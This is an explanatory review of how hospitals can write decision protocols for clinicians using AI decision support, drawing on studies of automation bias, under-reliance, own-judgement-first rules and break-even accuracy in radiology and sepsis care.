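# Written decision protocols for clinicians who use AI decision support

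## What a written decision protocol is and why AI advice calls for one

A written decision protocol is a document or on-screen form that sets the order of steps a clinician follows, the checks they make and what they record when using AI decision support. AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, risk score, diagnosis or treatment suggestion about a particular patient. The share of US hospitals with predictive AI in their electronic health records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). The same article relays advice from ECRI, a nonprofit health care research organisation, that hospitals should define policies and roles for AI and require clinicians to document its use. It is less clear which steps prevent errors. Researchers have mostly tested single steps, often on stored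 cases with no patient waiting.

Take a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. If a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, doctors can give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. If the patient is bleeding, the same drug can make things much worse, so a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head comes first. The AI flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist looks and sees no blood. (The case is a hypothetical malpractice suit that researchers put to mock jurors in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In their version the AI was right, which the radiologist had no way of knowing.)

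The radiologist could look again, call a colleague, or report the scan as normal. The radiologist also has to decide whether to write down only the finding, or also that the AI disagreed and why the radiologist overruled it.

A policy of always trusting the clinician or always trusting the AI works badly when the two disagree. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021) compared radiologists' reports with a commercial AI on 4,946 emergency head CTs from 18 hospitals. They disagreed on 162 scans, and a neuroradiologist who reviewed those found 62 real bleeds, of which the radiologists had caught 33 and the AI the other 29. The AI also had a much higher false positive rate, 1.9% against 0.2% for the radiologists. These figures imply that when the AI flagged a scan the radiologist had called clear, there was a real bleed roughly one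 time in four. Of the bleeds that radiologists missed, 85% fell outside regular working hours, when it is hard to work out a procedure for handling disagreements on the spot.

### Kinds of AI advice and when they arrive

Triage software analyses each new scan and moves suspicious ones up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device, and the entry in FDA's *Product Classification* allows the software to prioritise a scan and notify someone, but not to provide any other information from the image. The radiologist receives its flag before opening the scan and can easily treat it as a diagnosis. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026, warns against doing so unless a practice has made an informed decision to use the product "off-label".

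Other software marks the image itself. FDA guidance describes computer-assisted detection devices as systems that identify, mark or highlight features to direct attention to them. With these devices, the hospital can choose when the radiologist sees the AI output. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, sets out the options. In concurrent reading, the output is visible from the start. In second-reader use, it appears only after the radiologist has read the image unaided. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of lung-nodule detection, includes a system that supports both modes, so the choice of product does not always determine the timing.

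Risk scores, such as the estimated chance that a patient is developing sepsis, usually appear in the health record automatically. This can happen at any point in a hospital stay, sometimes before the clinician has considered the problem. Treatment suggestions tend to come later, when the clinician is choosing a drug or ordering a test. US law excludes certain decision support functions from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, so a hospital cannot assume that a regulator has reviewed every score on the screen.

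Language models are different again, because the clinician usually starts the exchange by describing a case and asking for possible diagnoses. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with a customised version of GPT-4, tested two sequences. With the AI as first opinion, doctors saw its output before giving their own assessment. With the AI as second opinion, doctors gave their assessment first, and the model then compared it with its own and criticised both.

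### From making the decision to reviewing one

All of these tools change the clinician's job. Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, describe a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". They wrote this issue brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded it but does not necessarily share its views. A clinician who used to build a diagnosis from scratch now accepts, rejects or revises one produced by software, and is the last check before it affects the patient. That works only if people review well and consistently, and Biro and Salvador doubt that they always do. They compare the change with the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots went from flying to monitoring. The early results, they write, included missed warnings, over-trust and lost manual skills.

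Research on people and automation supplies the four psychological effects that the AHRQ brief lists:

- Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that is usually right. After the software has cleared a thousand scans correctly, the radiologist looks less hard at the next.
- Functional fixedness is difficulty in thinking past the most obvious solution. Once the screen suggests a bleed, a harmless explanation for the same bright patch comes to mind less readily.
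- Confirmation bias is a preference for information that fits what one already believes. An AI result that matches the radiologist's first impression gets less scrutiny.
- Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, so that wrong advice causes errors. Time pressure and heavy workload make it more likely, and those are often the reasons for buying the software.

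Complacency and confirmation bias can cause errors even when the clinician and the AI agree, so a protocol that requires extra care only after a disagreement will not catch a bleed that both missed.

The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. As noted in the AHRQ brief, clinicians who trust the tools too little can spend extra time reviewing every output and get no benefit. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that AI advice improved decisions in some but not in others. Software that gave reasons for its suggestions could raise clinicians' trust, including their trust in wrong suggestions. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", where clinicians rely on the advice only when that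 is warranted. But a clinician with one patient and one output rarely knows whether it is. Most of the steps in a protocol are meant to help the clinician find out, or to limit the harm from guessing wrong.

### The parts of a protocol

A full protocol has seven parts, though many hospitals will write only some of them:

- Scope: which software and version the protocol covers, for which patients and which clinical question.
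- Own judgement: whether the clinician must record an assessment before the AI output appears, a rule known as own judgement first.
- Display: when the output appears and in what form, and what the clinician does if it is late or missing.
- Checks: what the clinician must look at before accepting or rejecting the advice.
- Disagreement rule: what happens when clinician and AI differ. This may be a second look or arbitration, a fixed procedure, often a further reader or a consensus meeting, for settling the matter.
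- Record: what goes into the patient's file, including the reason for any override, which is a clinician's decision to act against an alert or AI recommendation.
- Audit: who counts the disagreements and errors afterwards, and who has to act on them.

For the head CT, a hospital might have the radiologist write down "no bleed", open the AI output, re-examine the area it points to, and call a second reader before anyone gives t-PA. The report would then include a line explaining why the flag did not change the reading. But if triage software has pushed the scan to the top of the list, the radiologist already knows what the AI found, and the first reading is not fully independent. One way to avoid this is to hide the reason for the new order. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) describes a clinical deployment in which the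 radiologists did not know that the AI had moved the scans. The median wait for a report on flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 minutes to 19.

Deciding when to display AI output involves a similar tension. In its 2026 UK consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks for the AI analysis to be complete before a human starts reading, but recommends hiding the output from trainees until they have formed their own interpretation. Whether a department can do both depends partly on the file format, because some systems deliver markings as a layer that the reader can switch off, while others burn them permanently into an extra image. A result may also not be ready at reading time, for several reasons that Tejani, Kohli and colleagues cover in a primer for radiologists (*AI for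 Radiology*, 2026).

The record and the audit also depend on each other. At a European congress session in March 2026, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project for a button that lets radiologists reject an AI finding, and insisted that somebody must check the rejected findings. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported that some in the audience worried a recorded disagreement could count against them. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends that departments track how often humans and AI disagree and assess how those disagreements affect patients.

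People often use "protocol" loosely for guidelines, alerts and training courses, which do different jobs. A clinical guideline is general professional advice that leaves room for judgement. The American College of Radiology states that its practice parameters are not inflexible rules and should not set a legal standard of care. A protocol is local and tells staff at one hospital what to do on a shift. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* connects the two by asking providers to write operating procedures that comply with national guidelines. An alert is a single message from the software, and the protocol covers what the clinician does on receiving it. A training course teaches knowledge and skills, including how to override a wrong output, but it cannot settle who makes a phone call during a night shift.

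### Sensitivity, specificity and the worth of one flag

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) reports both for AI detection of brain bleeds. Auditing radiologists reviewed 1,315 head CTs from a UK company that reports scans remotely for hospitals, and compared their own readings with the AI's.

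| | Auditor saw a bleed | Auditor saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| AI did not flag it | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

Sensitivity is 96 / 112, or 85.7%. Specificity is 1,134 / 1,203, or 94.3%. The radiologist in the head CT case needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which neither number measures. The top row gives that probability as 96 / 165, or 58%. Most patients do not have a bleed, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false flags.

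The 58% would not carry over to another hospital. At a clinic where only 2% of scans show a bleed, the same software would catch about 17 of the 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans and wrongly flag about 56 of the other 980 scans, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft recommends that suppliers declare sensitivity and specificity with every analysis, which is useful, but a protocol should also tell staff what share of flags are right at their own site.

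The checks might cover motion blur, tumours and calcified structures, which accounted for 50 of the 69 false flags in the audit and which a radiologist can look for. The audit's percentages call for some caution. A single auditor judged each scan and could see the AI's output, so Pettet and colleagues call their results agreement rather than sensitivity and specificity, though they are calculated the same way. Four of the seven authors worked for the software's maker. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96% for other products in clinical conditions.

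The rule for combining human and AI judgements also affects sensitivity and specificity. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, used a computer to combine ten radiologists' readings of 427 knee MRI images with an AI model's, under eight different rules. Under one rule, the AI rechecked every image the radiologist had called normal, and its answer was final. Sensitivity was 95.2% and specificity 70.0%. When another radiologist settled disagreements between the first reader and the AI, the figures were 83.0% and 91.5%. The readers, model and images were the same throughout, so the study tested only the rule for handling disagreement. It used test cases, and no radiologist had the chance to see the AI's answer and reconsider.

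### Test cases and live care

In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored cases with known reference answers. Researchers can have the same person read with and without AI, or deliberately insert wrong advice, which they could hardly do with real patients. But the setting is artificial. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes a study in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest radiographs, half of them with malignant nodules, a far higher share than clinicians see in practice. The same review describes a live breast screening programme in which an arbitrator re-examined mammograms that two radiologists had cleared but the AI had flagged, and found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. People who expect disease in every second image probably search differently from people who expect it a few times in a thousand.

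Studies in live care include the queue, the interruptions and the consequences for the patient, so they can measure treatment and delay directly. They are worse at counting misses, because a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI miss may be discovered only when the patient returns. Computer simulations are a third type of study, which replays past data under a new rule. In the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a simulation of AI triage cut the average reporting time for a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, while in a live deployment for clots in the lung the time fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The conditions differ, so comparing these results doesn't show how much simulations overstate the benefit, but it would be unwise to plan staffing around the simulated result.

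Studies called "trials" can offer different kinds of evidence. *From Tool to Teammate* was a randomised controlled trial that tested when licensed US doctors should see the AI's opinion, but it used written vignettes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

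## How clinicians accept, reject and adapt AI advice

Automation bias and under-reliance have both been common in experiments. Nearly all of these experiments used test cases, and most showed clinicians the AI output before they had settled on an answer.

### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports how often they chose the right category:

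| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is so large partly because it compares good advice with bad advice, and neither column shows how the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible to bad advice, but a department can't use it to predict how many wrong readings to expect. Dratsch proposed showing the probability behind each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

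People also follow bad advice from humans. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A colleague who gives an opinion before the second reading can therefore do as much harm as the software.

When an AI wrongly marks a region of an image, the radiologist can check that region, but a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a check. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately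 included many AI errors: 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms, alongside 26 correctly marked cancers and 6 unmarked normal cases.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Their eyes also paused slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times per second against 0.47. This rate covers the whole case, so it doesn't show whether they looked at the tumour. Taib and colleagues read the drop as reduced search effort, which would be expected if readers treat an unmarked image as safe. RSNA (2025) had reported an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI improved detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because software that draws attention to the areas it marks could easily draw it away from everything else.

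The AI's false alarms did not mislead these readers, whose specificity on those cases rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. Most of the readers had been wrongly suspicious of these mammograms when working alone, so whatever caused the software's errors had probably misled them too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided, but only two did with AI. The AI had flagged three regions but scored them only 35, 35 and 10, so it may have helped because the low scores reassured readers.

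Setting the software to mark more could slow reading. AuntMinnie also reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The readers always did the AI round second, so memory of the cases could have affected the results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the readers had little experience working with AI and that the researchers tested only one vendor's product.

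Experience offered much better protection in a study of cerebral aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of blood vessels once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the plain images. Half of the scans contained at least one false mark.

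Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at the spot the AI falsely marked in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, that fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. For readers with intermediate experience, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance.

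The inexperienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant with so few readers. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%. Average reading time fell from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds, and every experience group saved time. A department that looked only at these averages would have no reason to suspect that its residents were ordering unnecessary scans.

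Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that commercial software must be tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about misses. The same belief could have hurt the mammography readers. Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. Better training in spotting AI errors would not change the outcome in such cases, because the radiologist already thinks the AI is wrong.

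Training has its limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations offered to a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

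Doctors who received three flawed AI recommendations out of six scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors who received only error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the second. These averages include the three sound recommendations, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger. All of the doctors had taken AI training, so the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added prompt on 72 AI-trained physicians.

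### Dismissing advice that is right

Making clinicians more sceptical may reduce automation bias, but clinicians can also fail to benefit from advice that is usually good. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible reasons.

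In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked more closely at how people weigh the advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each condition on a slider. The radiologists sometimes saw the AI's probability and sometimes the patient's clinical history. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

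The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's by about 18% of the usual gap between them. Distrust doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little, because only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought that the AI was inaccurate. On average, their performance did not improve. They did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but worse when it gave an intermediate one.

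To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a person combines two pieces of evidence. It works in odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Here the strength of the evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI result should change the odds. A person who weighs both the AI result and their own reading correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated values were *b* = 0.26 for the AI and *d* = 0.87 for their own reading, so they gave the AI only about a quarter of its correct weight and their own reading nearly full weight. An AI result that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 would have multiplied them by about 1.8 (10 to the power of 0.26).

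Underweighting cannot be the only mistake, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off than someone who doesn't move. The second mistake was to treat the AI's assessment as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is possible but unlikely. The AI, working from the same shadow, gives a probability of 40%. That seems high for a condition most patients do not have, so the radiologist raises their estimate and counts the shadow twice. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the two assessments correctly would have lowered them.

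Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This conflicts with how hospitals buy and use these products. The conclusion rests on stored cases and an academic algorithm from 2019, and the calculation values a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. Still, it is a reason not to show every output to every reader by default. Clinical history, by contrast, improved the radiologists' estimates, so they could contribute something the AI lacked.

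*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets came from medicine, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the rest ranged from deepfake videos to beer reviews. People's own answers conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

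The rate at which people rejected correct advice matters more than the rate at which they accepted wrong advice, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. In 1,000 cases, the AI would correctly disagree with people in about 210, and they would reject its answer in roughly 139 of those. It would wrongly disagree in about 130, and they would accept its answer in 26. People would therefore lose about five times as many correct decisions by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice.

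This looks like the reverse of what Dratsch found, probably partly because the settings differed. Berger and colleagues counted cases in which a person's own answer opposed the AI's. Dratsch's radiologists could already see the AI's suggestion when they gave their assessment, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

### Adapting advice

All the studies so far treat advice as something a clinician either takes or leaves, but a doctor can often accept half of a treatment plan or change the dose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined such decisions in sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. The doctor has to decide how much fluid to give, or whether to remove some with diuretics, and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

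The AI finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment that had the lowest hospital death rate. It chooses from 12 combinations of four fluid options and three vasopressor options. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treating clinicians' decisions. But the advantage shrank significantly in two groups for whom a doctor would most want help, patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups, the AI's estimated performance was slightly below the clinicians', though the difference was within the range of chance.

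The researchers then wrote six cases based on real patients of this difficult kind and gave them to 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician decided four to six cases, choosing from 14 to 16 possible plans. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. The researchers randomised the physicians to one of three advice formats and withheld the advice on one of each physician's cases to measure unaided decisions.

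| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal if the physician had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment: the single plan with the lowest predicted mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider: two or three plans with low predicted mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid: one to three plans with the highest predicted mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |

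The physicians who saw a single recommendation made better decisions than the poor advice they were given. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the AI helped.

Sivaraman and colleagues counted a plan as adjacent to the AI's recommendation if it matched on either fluid or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. If the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, for example, giving the fluid and adding one vasopressor would be adjacent. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians.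 The increase under poor advice could be chance on its own, but the difference between the effects of poor and good advice was clear. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation.

Given that last finding, the best plan in the six cases must often have been one step from the AI's bad one, so a physician who stayed close to the AI's plan had a good chance of choosing it. A recommendation further from the best plan might have been harder to correct.

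Physicians also showed ordinary automation bias. Those who saw the AI's recommendation picked the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

The two other formats were less directive, which was supposed to preserve the physicians' own reasoning, but it didn't. Physicians who saw several options moved towards them whether the options were good or bad. Those who saw warnings sometimes followed a bad one. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, they chose a listed plan 4.1% of the time, against 15.5% unaided. Some complained of conflicting suggestions, and 23 wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do. A single plan may have left more attention for the patient. One physician reported spending longer on the case because it felt "like someone else was watching over me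 judging my decision". But only seven people wrote that the AI had made them think harder, so that explanation is tentative.

This evidence supports showing one clear recommendation first in the display step, at least in hard cases. However, it comes from test cases with mostly academic physicians, and uses expert ratings as a proxy for survival. A protocol's record may need a third option besides "followed" and "overrode" for cases such as a doctor accepting the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor.

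### Two rates to measure

Counting how often clinicians agree with the AI is easy, and it says little about whether they should have. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that separated good agreement from bad. They use a definition of appropriate reliance that has two parts: telling right advice from wrong, and acting on the difference. (Only two of the experiments used experts, so the field knows much more about novices.) A department needs two numbers to get at this:

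- Acceptance of wrong advice: of the cases in which the AI was wrong, the share in which the clinician's final decision followed it.
- Rejection of right advice: of the cases in which the AI was right, the share in which the final decision went against it.

People can make more appropriate decisions overall without getting better at telling good AI advice from bad, as an experiment outside medicine shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and the researchers compared a plain interface with one that added explanations and a breakdown of the advice. The share of appropriate decisions was 61.8% with the plain interface and 66.9% with the additions. Rejection of right advice fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, but acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. People accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong, which improved their decisions overall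 because most of the advice was right.

Both rates can include cases in which the AI changed nothing. For example, if a clinician and an AI independently make the same mistake, the case counts as acceptance of wrong advice. To exclude such cases, a department needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking at changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. The department also has to find out which decisions were correct, which may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. If it checks only the disagreements, it will miss the cases that the clinician and the AI both got wrong.

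### How accurate the AI has to be

The effect of advice on a department's results depends on how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice, and on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, then:

accuracy with AI = *p* × (accuracy when AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when AI is wrong)

In Dratsch's 40 test mammograms the simulated AI was right 28 times, so *p* was 0.70. For the inexperienced readers this gives 0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8%, or 61.7%. For the very experienced it gives 71.3%. Whether those totals are good or bad depends on how the readers would have done without AI. The break-even point is the value of *p* at which the AI neither helps nor harms. Setting accuracy with AI equal to unaided accuracy and solving for *p* gives:

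break-even *p* = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when AI is wrong) / (accuracy when AI is right − accuracy when AI is wrong)

Dratsch's results do not include accuracy without AI, so the table below assumes a figure for it. The table illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real product.

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
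| 60% | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% | 80% | 67% |
| 75% | 92% | 89% | 80% |

Assuming an unaided accuracy of 70%, inexperienced readers would need an AI that is right at least 84% of the time to do no worse than they would unaided. Very experienced readers would need only 67%, because they resist wrong advice better. But inexperienced readers are probably less accurate unaided, which would lower their threshold. If their unaided accuracy were 60%, the threshold would also be 67%.

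Other studies give quite different inputs for the break-even calculation. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice. If they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI would need to be right 67% of the time for them to break even. If they were right more than 62.5% of the time alone, even a perfect AI would make them less accurate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for breast findings 84.0% of the time with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Assuming they would be right 75% of the time alone, they would break even with an AI that was right 46% of the time.

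The formula implicitly assumes that clinicians working alone are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. They usually aren't, because some images are hard for both clinicians and the AI. It is better to measure the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice separately, each against the same clinicians' unaided answers. Break-even is then the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

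*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, allows this calculation because participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the break-even point is 4.8 / 18.2, or about 26%. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so their break-even point is 42%. Both are much lower than the break-even points in the table, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer.

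*p* is also not a fixed property of the software. The thyroid review describes a live experiment where 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool, and the tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was scanning. Updates to the AI or the imaging machine can also change *p*. Hall quotes an editorial on the eye-tracking study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that readers used to good performance may overlook such a change, and advised each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases.

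A single accuracy figure also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. A screening department would do better to run the calculation only on patients with cancer, using the AI's sensitivity as *p*. Suppose the AI catches 90% of cancers, and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the other 10%, as they did in the eye-tracking study. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so readers must gain about 3.6 points on the cancers the AI catches to break even. A loss of that size would barely change overall accuracy, because fewer than one in a hundred screening mammograms shows a cancer.

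## Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI output

When clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI output, their department gets the unaided answers it needs to measure how AI advice changes decisions. The evidence that this practice also prevents errors is mixed. Supporters expect it to, because a radiologist who has already searched a scan and committed to an answer should be less likely to accept a wrong AI answer, but in several experiments clinicians did at least as well when they saw the AI output first.

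### How the rule works

For the head CT case, the steps would be:

1. The radiologist opens the scan and the patient's history. The AI output stays hidden.
2. The radiologist enters an answer that someone could later compare with the AI's, such as "no bleed", along with how sure they are and what they would do next.
3. The software saves the entry with the time and locks it.
4. The AI output appears.
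5. The radiologist keeps the answer or changes it. A change goes in as a second entry, and the first one stays in the record.

Researchers have built several systems that record a clinician's judgement before showing the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave radiologists a form to record how likely each finding was, whether they would report it and whether they would consult a colleague. The AI's estimates appeared only after they clicked a button. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for eye doctors that runs the AI in the background. What it shows depends on how the AI's assessment compares with the doctor's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) required doctors to revise or keep their first answers after reading the AI's.

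It is worth the extra click to ask clinicians how confident they are both before and after they see the AI output. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) treat a change in confidence as a sign that the AI had an effect, even if the answer stayed the same.

A first entry is useful only if the clinician has given it some thought. On Fogliato's form, every likelihood started at 0% and every answer at "no", and about three quarters of the likelihoods were still at 0% when the radiologists finished. Most of the findings were absent, but nobody could tell from an unchanged 0% whether the radiologist had looked for the finding or just clicked through. A required field that starts blank would at least make the clinician enter an answer.

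Clinicians also depart from the procedure. In Everett's trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first broke it on at least one case, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's opinion first all followed the procedure, probably because theirs had fewer steps. A clinician who follows every step can still get the first answer wrong and then defend it.

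### One anchor in place of another

Anchoring is the influence of early information on a person's later judgement. A radiologist who sees the AI output first reads the scan with the AI's answer already in mind. Fogliato and colleagues measured this effect in 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 stored X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start. The other eight entered their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's estimates.

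The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red triangle beside any finding that scored 60% or more. A finding that scores 59% hardly differs from one that scores 60%, except for the triangle. The radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it.

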